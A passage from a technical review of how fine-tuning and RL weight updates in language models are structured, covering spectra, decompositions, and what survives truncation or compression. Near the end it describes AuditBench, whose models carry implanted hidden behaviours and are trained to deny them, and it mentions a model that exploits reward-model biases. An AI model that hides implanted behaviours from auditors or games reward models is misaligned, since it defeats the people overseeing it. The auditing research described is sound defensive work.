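| k | 0.064 | 0.536 | 8.4 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 9 |
| v | 0.251 | 0.535 | 2.1 | 0.032 | 0.407 | 13 |
| o | 0.057 | 0.251 | 4.4 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 25 |
| gate | 0.064 | 0.492 | 7.7 | 0.021 | 0.387 | 18 |
| up | 0.072 | 0.492 | 6.8 | 0.020 | 0.386 | 19 |
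| down | 0.139 | 0.493 | 3.5 | 0.028 | 0.387 | 14 |

Some of the differences come from matrix shape alone. The k update on Qwen has twice the stable rank of the q update, but the two are about equally far below noise. Matrices with different fractions can also have similar stable ranks. A v matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B has at most 128 directions, so its fraction of 0.251 means a stable rank of about 32, close to the 29 of a q matrix, which has 896 directions available. The v matrices still raise the model's average fraction to 0.097, compared with 0.071 for the other six types.

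Relative to noise, the least concentrated update is v on Qwen but k on SmolLM2, where o is the most concentrated. Within each model, though, training on Wikipedia or Python code produced nearly the same profile across module types as training on instruction examples. On Qwen, the v update's stable rank relative to noise was 0.227 for Wikipedia and 0.243 for code. The profile therefore seems to depend more on the model than on alignment content.

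The pretrained weights partly explain these differences between modules. On Qwen, q also has the lowest stable rank among the pretrained matrices and v the highest, and the down update (0.139) is no more concentrated than the pretrained down weights (0.135). The match is only partial, because on SmolLM2 v has the highest stable rank among the pretrained matrices but not among the updates. These figures describe finished updates, so they do not show whether an adapter should cover attention, the MLP or both.

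### Depth

Stable rank varies much less with depth. Altaf divided each network into quarters and found that, from first to last, the SFT update had stable ranks of 0.094, 0.099, 0.103 and 0.091 on Qwen, and 0.023, 0.027, 0.029 and 0.021 on SmolLM2. The updates from training on Wikipedia and code were also slightly less concentrated in the middle of the network than at the ends, so the slight rise in the middle is not specific to instruction tuning.

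These values describe the shape of the updates at each depth but not their size. He and Cao provide some evidence on size from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The leading singular values of its instruct version shrank by roughly the same amount, about 10%, in every layer and every type of matrix, so each layer's weights changed by at least about that much.

### Activation patching in the middle layers

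An experiment on activations seems to point the other way. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching, a three-step method, to compare the base and instruct versions of the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

1. Run both models on the same text and record the hidden state at every layer.
2. Run the base model again, but replace its hidden state at one layer with the instruct model's.
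3. Measure how much this raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Patching helped most around layer 8 and had little effect in early and late layers. Patching in the opposite direction, from base to instruct, changed little. Chaudhury concludes that a few middle layers hold the effect of preference tuning.

A weight norm measures how much one layer's matrices changed, regardless of input. Patching acts on hidden states, and the hidden state at layer 8 depends on the text and on every weight change up to that layer. If training had changed only layer 2, patching any later layer would still transfer the effect. A layer could also have a large update that acts on directions the test inputs rarely use. A peak in the patching effect at layer 8 is therefore compatible with updates of equal size in every layer.

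The small effect in late layers is puzzling. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the last layer, so replacing the full state there should make the base model behave almost like the instruct model. If this barely changed the preference for the better answer, either the two models hardly differ on these 80 pairs or the patch replaced less than the full state. In the first case, the peak at layer 8 would come from combining half of one model with half of the other.

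Chaudhury also fitted a sparse regression that predicts the patching effect from how far apart the two models' activations are at each layer. The regression kept only layer 8, with a negative coefficient (−0.18), so larger differences there predicted smaller gains. Such regressions tend to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and neighboring layers are correlated because each adds to the state it receives.

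Another test patched only the four strongest components of the activations at layer 9, and the effect was about as large as with all of them. This low rank is in the activations and does not limit the rank of ΔW. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of variance in those four components, about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. The training method is unclear too, since one figure labels the tuned model DPO while the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of small models and covers all the training from base to chat, not just preference training.

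### Writing an update in the pretrained directions

An update can also be located relative to the pretrained matrix it changes. The singular value decomposition W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ splits that matrix into rank-one channels, each with an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ. Qi and colleagues express the update in terms of these directions and divide it into three parts.

1. Compute P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀. The entry in row i and column j shows how strongly the update sends input along vⱼ to output along uᵢ.
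2. The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing channels. This part is the rescaling.
3. The off-diagonal entries connect the input of one channel to the output of another. This part is the rotation.
4. The remainder, ΔW − U₀PV₀ᵀ, reads from inputs or writes to outputs that the pretrained matrix did not use. This part is the routing.

The three parts are perpendicular, so their energies add up to the energy of the update. For example, in a matrix with rows (10, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), the third input doesn't affect the output. If the update has rows (2, 1, 3) and (1, 0, 1), the rescaling part contains the entries 2 and 0, with an energy of 4. The rotation part contains two entries of 1, with an energy of 2. The routing part is the third column, with an energy of 9 + 1 = 10. Routing accounts for 62.5% of the total energy of 16.

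The pretrained directions generally differ from the update's own singular directions, which truncation uses, so a rank-one update can be spread across every entry of P.

The change to a square matrix has no routing part, because the matrix's singular directions already span all inputs and outputs. In a k or v matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, routing makes the output depend on parts of the token vector that previously had no effect on it. In the up and gate matrices, routing produces combinations of the expanded coordinates that the matrix could not produce before.

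A matrix's shape therefore determines most of the split between rotation and routing. For a random update to a matrix with shorter side m and longer side n, routing would get 1 − m/n of the energy on average, and rescaling only 1/n. The table compares this prediction, averaged over the seven matrices of a layer, with the routing shares that Qi and colleagues measured.

| Base model | Random update | SFT update | Later update |
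|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 26.5% | 26.4% (DPO) |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 49.2% | 49.4% (DPO) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 39.7% | 46.9% (RL) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.2% | 54.8% | 58.5% (DPO) |

Most of the measured shares are close to the values expected at random, so a large routing share is weak evidence of what training did. Qi and colleagues also attribute the split mainly to matrix shape. The rescaling share is more informative because its random value is about 0.01% to 0.02% in these models. It was 20.4% in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 14.9% in the SFT stage of Klear-Reasoner, which was trained from Qwen3-8B. In the other nine SFT updates it was at most 1.1%.

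### Removing the rescaling part

To test which parts matter for behavior, Qi and colleagues added them back to the starting weights separately and in combination, then measured each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The full update improved this score by at least one point in 25 training steps. In 24 of these, keeping rotation and routing but dropping the rescaling left the model within 4.3 points of the fully updated model's score.

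The exception was the distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which fell by 20.3 points, from 49.2% to 28.9%, below its base model's 31.3%. Without the rescaling, it got stuck in loops of reconsidering its answers and wrote "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per answer, up from 46.4.

The count of 24 out of 25 overstates the evidence, for three reasons.

- In seven of the 25 steps, the entire gain from training was smaller than 4.3 points. The starting model would have passed the test with no update at all.
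- In most steps, the rescaling part had almost no energy to remove. Qi and colleagues ran a control that removed a random part of equal size, and outside the two models with large rescaling shares neither removal had a clear effect. In the Klear model, dropping the rescaling cost 4.3 points and dropping a random part cost 15.2. In the distilled model, the figures were 20.3 and 5.0. The two informative cases therefore point in opposite directions.
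- Two of the 25 steps are the UniReason models, whose starting checkpoint was in doubt. *The Path Not Taken* compares them with Qwen3-14B-Base and finds 68.3% of the RL model's weights unchanged. A model trained from the chat version would almost certainly share far fewer weights with the base. This all but confirms that Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong checkpoint.

Rotation and routing sometimes helped only when combined. In the Klear SFT step, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 60.4%, rotation alone gave 9.5% and routing alone 9.7%, both worse than no update. Together they gave 56.1%, so the two parts of a large update evidently depend on each other. The parts of smaller updates worked better separately. In a DPO step that raised a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from 43.5% to 49.7%, rotation alone gave 45.0% and routing alone 48.5%.

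### The nearly constant spectrum

The rescaling part is small because training hardly changes the shape of the pretrained spectrum. For every update, Qi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999 between the ordered singular values of W before and after training. The stable rank of W changed by at most 3.2%, although the updates had stable ranks from 6.6 to 382.

This constancy is partly due to the small size of the updates. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. For the SFT update of OLMo 2 7B, that limit is about 7% of the largest pretrained singular value, based on the published stable ranks, and the largest observed movement averaged 0.6%. A random update would also stay far below the limit because it rarely lines up with any one pretrained channel.

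He and Cao found that training multiplies the leading singular values by a nearly uniform factor. This is compatible with a spectrum that looks constant when measured by cosine, since two vectors that differ only in length have a cosine of 1. Qi and colleagues' numbers fit uniform scaling in their two models with large rescaling shares. In the Klear model, the rescaling part is about 11% of the size of the weights (√0.149 × 29%), and the largest change in any singular value averaged 8.6% of the top singular value. For the distilled model, the figures are about 9% and 7.9%.

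The distilled model is also He and Cao's main example of a reasoning model. They found that its o matrices have higher scaling factors than its other matrices, as in all their reasoning models but not in the instruct models. Rescaling matrices by different factors changes their relative strength, which may be why this model needed the rescaling. Neither group tested that explanation.

The choice of measure also explains why two studies that examined the Klear models disagree about SFT. *The Path Not Taken* concludes that SFT distorts the spectrum and RL preserves it, while Qi and colleagues conclude that both preserve it. *The Path Not Taken* divides the size of the change in the singular values by their original size, so a uniform 10% shrinkage counts as a drift of 0.10 but leaves the cosine at 1. The contrast with RL also comes partly from the size of the updates, because the Klear SFT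 update was 29% of the size of the weights and the RL update that followed was 0.2%.

The three studies agree that training leaves the relative strengths of the pretrained channels almost unchanged, at least among the strongest ones. Most of the update's energy goes into changing which inputs connect to which outputs.

### Coordinated rotation

He and Cao also compared the singular directions before and after training. For each matrix they computed U_baseᵀU_post and V_baseᵀV_post, whose entries are the cosines between old and new directions. The two products were nearly identical apart from signs, so the input and output directions rotated in almost the same way. They interpret this coordinated rotation as the part of training that carries its meaning.

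Any small update would produce much the same coordinated rotation of input and output directions, as a 2×2 example shows. Adding an off-diagonal entry of 0.5 to a diagonal matrix with singular values 10 and 9 turns the output directions by 12.5° and the input directions by 14.0°. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the same entry turns them by only 0.3° and 2.9°. Directions turn far only when their singular values are close together, and then the input and output directions turn by almost the same angle. Large pretrained matrices have many closely spaced singular values, so coordinated rotation is not strong evidence that training did anything special.

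He and Cao's reference case, a separately pretrained model, doesn't address this because its weights are too different for the small-update argument to apply. A random update of the same size as the real one would be a better control.

They also conclude that the pretrained directions span the same spaces after training as before. For a rectangular matrix this can only be approximate, because any routing part of the update moves the weights outside those spaces. The departure is small. In OLMo 2 7B, the routing part of the SFT update is about 3.8% of the size of the weights, or 0.14% of their energy.

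### Reinforcement learning and the principal weights

*The Path Not Taken* makes the stronger claim that RL avoids the most important pretrained directions. Its main evidence is the positions of the weights that change. The study truncates each pretrained matrix to its strongest k directions and labels the positions of the largest entries in the result as principal weights. If RL chose positions at random, principal weights would make up the same share of the changed weights as of all weights. Their share was consistently lower, while the share of the smallest weights was higher than chance. DPO and SimPO also avoided the principal weights.

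Rounding could produce the same result, because bf16 rounds away small changes to large weights and principal weights tend to be large. When the study excluded principal positions with small weights, the overlap fell further, as we would also expect from rounding.

Two experiments tested the claim by intervening in training. In the first, the researchers rotated or permuted the internal coordinates of two layers of a Qwen3-4B base model, then compared which weights RL changed with and without this intervention. The overlap fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the location of the changes depends on the pretrained weights. That dependence would exist under either explanation, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

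In the second experiment, they trained only selected weights. Training the principal half of the weights moved the model away from its starting behavior most slowly. Training the small and non-principal weights, roughly 70% of the total, closely matched ordinary RL in behavior and accuracy. Rounding may contribute to these results too.

Tests with adapters depend less on rounding. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts from the strongest pretrained directions instead of from zero. At ranks 8, 32 and 64, it gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in RL, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. The collapse is weaker evidence than it appears because PiSSA's factors A and B start out larger, so the same learning rate changes the weights more.

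In the five RL runs that changed many of the same weights, the shared changes formed stripes along the rows of the q, k and v matrices and along the columns of the o matrices. These rows and columns correspond to coordinates inside attention heads, so the runs overlapped partly because they changed the same head coordinates.

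## How much behavior survives when an update is truncated

Truncating a weight update directly tests which parts of it the model's behavior depends on. The update's spectrum and location don't show this. Researchers subtract the starting weights from the trained weights, decompose each update, and add only its k strongest directions back to the starting weights. They then compare the resulting model with the starting and fully trained models on a benchmark.

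Measuring how much behavior survives truncation requires the starting model's score as well as the fine-tuned model's. If fine-tuning raises a score from 40 to 60 and the model with the truncated update scores 55, it has kept 92% of the final score but only 75% of the gain.

The energy that a truncated update keeps is a poor guide to this share. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) approximates the effect of any edit on the loss by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight and adding up the products. For truncation, discarding direction i changes the loss by about

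−σᵢ × (uᵢᵀGvᵢ),

where G is the gradient and the bracket is the slope of the loss along that direction. Energy depends on σᵢ² and ignores the slope. Truncating the earlier example matrix, which has one strong direction and ninety-nine weak ones, to rank one discards half the energy but 91% of the plain sum of singular values, so if the slope were the same in every direction, the model would lose 91% of the update's benefit. The slope can also have either sign. Some directions make a benchmark score worse, and discarding them improves it. The approximation is only reliable for small edits, but it explains why truncated models sometimes beat the fully trained ones.

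### Early results on storage

Much of the evidence comes from work on storing many fine-tuned versions of one base model in less space. In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on eight language-understanding tasks and truncated the updates. The average score was 89.4 with the full update, 86.2 at rank 8, 88.2 at rank 32 and 89.1 at rank 256.

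At rank 8, scores fell most on two tasks. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1 to 83.7, and the score for judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 92.2 to 86.0. The other six tasks lost between 0.4 and 4.4 points. Training on those two tasks took about 37 times as long as training on the others, and Ryu and colleagues suspect that it changed the weights much more. That fits the evidence that rank grows with training.

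They also tried dividing a fixed amount of storage among the layers by giving more directions to those whose spectra declined slowly, which minimizes the total discarded energy. The best results came from an allocation halfway between this one and an equal rank for every layer. They conceded that minimizing discarded energy is not quite the same as reproducing the model's internal representations.

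Truncation improved the scores of Dolly, a chat model fine-tuned on about 15,000 instructions. On a set of question-answering and reasoning tests, the 3B base model averaged 54.3, Dolly averaged 55.6, and Dolly with its update cut to rank 8 and stored in 4 bits averaged 58.1. These tests mostly measure abilities from pretraining, and Ryu and colleagues think truncation restored some of what fine-tuning had damaged. To show that the truncated 7B model could still follow instructions, they published only one example, in which it explained a type of neural network while the base model repeated the word "Response". This is weak evidence that instruction-following survived.

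### One bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, compared truncating the full base-to-chat update of Llama-2-7B with their own compression method. The method keeps only the sign of each entry of ΔW and multiplies the resulting matrix of +1s and −1s by the average absolute value of the entries. An optional second step adjusts this multiplier for each matrix so that the model's outputs on ordinary web text match those of the chat model.

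In the table, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench rates conversation on a ten-point scale.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 13.6 | not given |
| Update truncated to rank 16 | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |
| Update truncated to rank 128 | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| Signs only | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
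| Signs with adjusted scales | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Full chat model | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |

The rank-16 update kept 57% of the gain on TruthfulQA but made the model worse than the base model on GSM8K. A recovery rank is therefore meaningful only for a specific behavior. Six directions per matrix were enough to recover the safety of the DPO-trained model that Perin and colleagues studied, but 128 were not enough to recover the mathematical or conversational ability of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

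Rank 128 is the fair comparison with the signs because both take the same storage. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of signs takes 4096² bits, which equals the 16 × 128 × 8192 bits needed to store 128 directions as 16-bit numbers. The signs did much better than the rank-128 update on MT-Bench, about the same on GSM8K and worse on TruthfulQA. Adjusting the scales put the signs ahead on all three. The same adjustment lowered the rank-128 update's GSM8K score to 11.8.

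Keeping only the signs seems drastic, but it preserves more of the update than truncation does when the spectrum has a long tail.

1. Let a be the average absolute size of the entries. Replacing every entry by ±a leaves an average squared error equal to the average squared entry minus a².
2. The share of energy kept is therefore a² divided by the average squared entry. For normally distributed entries this is 2/π, or about 64%, whatever the rank.
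3. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the strongest 128 directions of a 4096 × 4096 noise matrix hold only about 11% of its energy.

A real update has more of its energy in its top directions than noise does, so truncation keeps more than 11% of the energy, but it keeps more than the signs do only if the top 128 directions hold more than about 64%. The signs also have an advantage that energy does not measure. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* shows that their errors in entry size sum to exactly zero over the matrix, because a is the average size. If the gradient is unrelated to the size of an entry, the effects of these errors on the loss largely cancel. Truncation errors do not balance this way, because truncation removes entire directions and whatever they contributed.

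### Many rough directions against a few exact ones

Singular directions can also be stored at low precision. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the storage at one sixteenth of the original update's size and varied how many bits it used for each number, since fewer bits leave room for more directions. The test model was WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model that was fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and scores 55.2 on GSM8K, compared with 11.0 for its base. The number of directions in the table is calculated from the paper's storage formula for a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

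| Bits per number | Directions kept | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 683 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |

With storage fixed, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the number of directions and adds very little rounding error. Each further bit removed roughly quadruples the energy of the rounding error, while the extra directions have smaller singular values and add less. The two effects balance at about three or four bits. BitDelta's signs scored 45.6 with the same storage.

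The best mixture spent 8 bits on the top two directions, 3 bits on the next 32 and 2 bits on the rest of the roughly 1,000 directions, and scored 53.6 on GSM8K. Ping and colleagues chose the mixture by that score, so the result is slightly inflated, but it also did well on other models and benchmarks.

| Fine-tuned model and benchmark | Base | Full update | Rank truncation | Signs | Delta-CoMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
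| Magicoder-7B, HumanEval (code) | 38.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafetyBench | 41.7 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 44.8 | 78.5 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 (from Mistral-7B), GSM8K | 52.2 | 77.1 | 50.5 | 70.3 | 74.8 |

Plain truncation kept 57% to 77% of the gain in the first three rows and none of it for OpenChat. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so its result does not show that the truncated model would refuse harmful requests.

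The long tail of a fine-tuning update carries useful information, since 683 rough directions beat 128 nearly exact ones by 8.5 points. But the model does not need the tail precisely, so a few bits per number are enough. *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* (2026) extends this approach with a method called PrinMix, which replaces the fixed mixture with an estimate of which parts of the update matter most and adds a correction step for the information lost. The paper reports better quality than earlier compression methods, especially on harder tasks.

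Ping and colleagues also tested whether truncating a full update works better than training an adapter of the same size from the start. They trained rank-128 adapters on the same data as the full fine-tunes, using one set of training settings. On GSM8K, the adapter scored 58.3, the truncated update 54.8, and full fine-tuning 65.4. On HumanEval, the adapter scored 17.6, the truncated update 26.2, and full fine-tuning 43.2. Because the truncated update did better on HumanEval at the same rank, the adapter's lower score there reflects its training rather than a limit of rank 128, and a different learning rate might have changed it.

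### Narrow fine-tunes survive at rank 32

Plain truncation worked much better in *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025), in which Amazon researchers truncated supervised fine-tuning updates to three of the company's Nova models and stored them as ordinary LoRA adapters. Rank 32 kept only 35% to 44% of the updates' energy. On medical multiple-choice questions, the smallest model scored 60.5% with its full update and 60.8% at rank 32. On questions about financial tables, it scored 85.0% with the full update and 83.5% at rank 32.

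Much of what the models learned from these updates was probably answer format. Vasani and colleagues deliberately left formatting instructions out of their prompts, and the base models scored zero or close to zero on both question sets. Every example shares a format, so training should concentrate it in a few strong directions. The datasets were also moderate in size. These updates differ in both respects from WizardMath's, which raised the base model's score from 11% to 55% on problems that require several steps of reasoning.

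Losses were larger under stricter scoring. On the financial questions, the largest Nova model's answers matched the reference exactly 62.5% of the time with the full update, 55.2% at rank 32, 58% at rank 64 and 61% at rank 512.

Keeping more of the update's energy also did not always improve results within the same experiment. The medium-sized model matched 52.4% of financial answers exactly with the rank-32 update, 55.6% with the rank-512 update, and 48.5% with the full update. On a medical extraction task, the largest model found 100% of the expected fields at rank 32, which kept 36% of the energy, but only 50% at rank 512, which kept 68%. The base model also scores 50%, so the rank-512 figure may be a mistake in the experiment or the table. Vasani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot reliably choose a rank from energy curves alone and have to run the truncated model.

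### Truncating reinforcement learning updates

DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is a mathematics model made by training a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO. In an informal online write-up, Vu reports truncating the weight difference between the two models to rank 64, about 4% of the width of the matrices, and testing the resulting model on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems. Each score in the table is the accuracy of the most common answer among 8, 16 or 32 attempts.

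| Model | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 43.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 52.7% | 56.9% | 59.0% |
| Update truncated to rank 64 | 58.8% | 60.0% | 61.3% |

Vu highlights the truncated model's 2.3-point improvement over the full RL model at 32 attempts, which is less than one problem out of 30. The gap at 8 attempts is nearly two problems, still small enough to be chance. The result is better evidence that truncating to rank 64 does not hurt than that it helps. The truncated model's label also includes "CopyOther", which suggests that Vu copied the weights outside the decomposed matrices unchanged from the RL model.

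In a more systematic test, *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) truncated each update to k directions and then projected the result onto the pretrained matrix's singular directions. The method computes M = UᵀΔWₖV, where ΔWₖ is the truncated update and U and V hold the singular directions, and adds UMVᵀ to the starting weights. In the terms of Qi and colleagues, this removes the routing part of the update and keeps the rescaling and rotation.

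The size of the core is unclear because the published steps build U and V from only the k strongest pretrained directions, while the equations use all of them. For DeepScaleR, keeping 1% of the directions means about 15 per matrix, so a core built from the strongest 15 would have at most 44,000 numbers across the whole model. Zhang and colleagues report 9 million, which fits the equations much better. If U and V include every pretrained direction, the projection doesn't change square matrices, and the method is plain truncation, except that it also removes routing from the rectangular ones.

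For each model, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest rank that matched the full RL model to within evaluation noise. Scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts per problem. The last column of each group was calculated for this report.

| RL model | Rank kept | AIME 2024: before, full, truncated | Gain kept | AIME 2025: before, full, truncated | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 31.7, 40.3, 40.2 | 99% | 24.0, 29.6, 29.0 | 89% |
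| Polaris, 4B | 10% | 72.5, 78.8, 78.0 | 88% | 63.4, 75.2, 72.2 | 75% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | 74.5, 79.6, 78.9 | 87% | 70.8, 75.8, 75.1 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | 22.1, 50.2, 49.0 | 96% | 19.6, 36.9, 36.6 | 98% |

The DeepScaleR row is consistent with Vu's finding that a small part of the update preserves its benefit, although Vu's scores are higher because they use majority votes. The claim that the method keeps over 99% of performance is based on final scores. The method keeps 75% to 99% of the improvement from RL, though this range is somewhat uncertain because each score is based on 30 problems.

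The 7B model needed by far the highest rank and gained the most. It was also the only one trained from a model with no previous fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rank to this less specialized starting point. The larger gain could explain it equally well, because the other three models had already learned to reason at length and had less left to learn from RL. JustRL, a model trained for more than 4,000 steps, recovered only about 43% accuracy on AIME 2024 with the projection, less than its full version. Zhang and colleagues also found the method less suitable for RL on code that starts directly from a base model, which may have to learn formats and tool conventions that it did not learn in pretraining.

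In the 32B OLMo model, whose RL training mixed several kinds of task, skills other than mathematics also survived truncation. At 1% of the rank, its score fell from 92.4% to 92.1% on a test of following precise instructions and rose from 67.6% to 69.1% on a set of programming problems.

Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the discarded part of an RL update suppresses variety in the model's answers. When they counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, the truncated DeepScaleR overtook the full model at k = 2 and the truncated OLMo model did so at k = 4. With 256 attempts per problem, the truncated model solved 26 of the 30 problems and the full model solved 25. A simpler explanation is that any edit that moves the weights part of the way back to the starting model could recover some of its variety. Before RL, the 1.5B model solved 80% of AIME 2024 problems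 at least once in 32 attempts, and after RL it solved 76.7%. The controls that Zhang and colleagues list include truncation without projection and random projections, which did worse, but not simply scaling down the update.

### The Timber edit and its re-test

Altaf ran that missing control on *Timber*, a related method by Wu and colleagues. Timber edits a chat model by computing the eRank of each matrix's update, keeping that many of the strongest directions at full strength, and multiplying the rest by a factor λ below one (Wu and colleagues recommend 0.2). They report that the edit raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%.

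The eRank of an update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff falls far down the spectrum. For Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that the cutoff leaves 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the energy, at full strength. The edit therefore weakens only the last 1.1% of the energy, and rounding to bf16 then distorts the edit by 16% of its size.

Altaf compared this edit with two others. One used the stable rank as the cutoff, which leaves only 41% of the energy at full strength. The other multiplied each matrix's whole update by a single factor, averaging 0.75, to make it as small as the update with the stable-rank cutoff. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with eight attempts per problem.

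| Edit to the Qwen3-0.6B update | Single attempt | Change (95% interval) | Solved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | – | 85.1% |
| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 62.3% | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | 85.3% |
| Timber, tail × 0.5 | 63.1% | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | 85.9% |
| Stable-rank cutoff, tail × 0.5 | 62.9% | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8% | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | 87.8% |

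Shrinking the update evenly performed better than both spectral edits. It also raised the share of problems solved in eight attempts by 2.7 percentage points, which supports the simpler explanation for the extra variety in the truncated RL models.

On the first 300 problems, Altaf removed the tails completely instead of shrinking them. Removing Timber's 1.1% of the energy changed single-attempt accuracy by +0.5 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +2.3. Removing the 59% of the energy beyond the stable rank changed it by −4.2 points, with an interval from −6.9 to −1.4. That drop is most of the 5-point gap Altaf measured on GSM8K between the base model (59.5%) and the chat model (64.5%). The gap is only a rough guide, because the base model's prompt included eight worked examples and the chat model's did not.

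On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, Timber's edit changed accuracy by less than a point at each of the three values of λ that Altaf tried, while the stable-rank edit lowered it by 4.6 points and uniform shrinkage lowered it by 3.1. Altaf's intervals for the last two just include zero. The edits were also stronger than on the other benchmark, with the stable-rank tail at 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the matching uniform factor at about 0.66 instead of 0.75. A milder uniform shrinkage might not have lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

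Altaf did not reproduce the five-point gain that Wu and colleagues reported. At λ = 0.2 the change was +0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +4.0. This wasn't a strict replication, because the prompts, answer scoring and length limit all differed, although doubling the limit made no difference. A five-point gain on 198 questions is also only about ten questions, and chance could produce much of it. Altaf tested only one small model, with its extended reasoning switched off.

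### Rank-one truncation and hidden behaviors

Researchers have also truncated updates to find hidden behaviors in models. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to people who claim to work at a particular company. Its developers implanted each behavior with either documents that describe it or transcripts that demonstrate it, then trained the models not to admit to it.

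In the truncation test, the auditors kept only the strongest direction of each matrix in a model's update, then asked the truncated model 15 questions that invited it to confess to unusual habits. A language model acting as investigator read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess named the implanted behavior. Audits succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned from documents and 18% to 38% of the time on models that had learned from transcripts. Ordinary questioning does at least as well on the transcript-trained models.

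The auditors hypothesized that the implanted behavior lies along the strongest direction and the changes from concealment training along weaker ones, but they describe this as unverified. The difference between the two groups may also have another source. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the models trained on transcripts 10.5%. A model that has only seen examples of a behavior may be unable to describe it, and truncation cannot recover a description the model never learned. The test also had no control in which the adapters were shrunk evenly, so it does not establish that the choice of direction matters.

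All 56 models learned their behaviors through LoRA adapters, which restrict updates to low rank. In the adapter the auditors examined most closely, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so a single direction held at least half of the energy in each of those matrices. The ordinary fine-tuning updates that Altaf measured spread their energy over hundreds of directions, and nobody has shown that truncating those updates to rank one would isolate a behavior.

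The method worked less well on an adapter that had learned more. The auditors tried it on a model with 52 separate habits, all of which exploit a reward model's biases, and the model's update had a higher stable rank. The investigator identified none of the habits at rank 1 and three at ranks 2 and 3. It suggested only at rank 3 that reward models were involved.

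## Whether safety and helpfulness occupy separate low-rank subspaces

Truncation can show that a few directions are enough to restore a behavior, but not what else those directions do. This matters for safety because some defenses assume that a model stores safe behavior in a small part of its weights, which developers could protect without affecting anything else. The assumption goes back largely to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), who concluded in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that the parts of a model that matter for safety are sparse and separable from those that make it useful.

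The idea that safety and helpfulness occupy separate low-rank subspaces assumes that safety is both concentrated and specific. Safety is concentrated if a few directions of the weight update are enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. It is specific if the directions that produce it affect little else. Either claim could be true without the other. A base model continues text instead of answering it, so the strongest directions of an alignment update might simply make the model reply as an assistant. Refusals and helpful answers would then appear together, and safety would be concentrated but not specific. Safety could also occupy 500 directions that no other skill uses, which would make it specific but not concentrated.

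### Recovering safety from three to six directions

The best evidence for concentration is the recovery rank of six that Perin and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, in separate runs with 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 examples, and the rank of six comes from the largest run. Three directions per matrix were enough for the other models they tested, the smallest Llama run and two versions of Mistral-7B.

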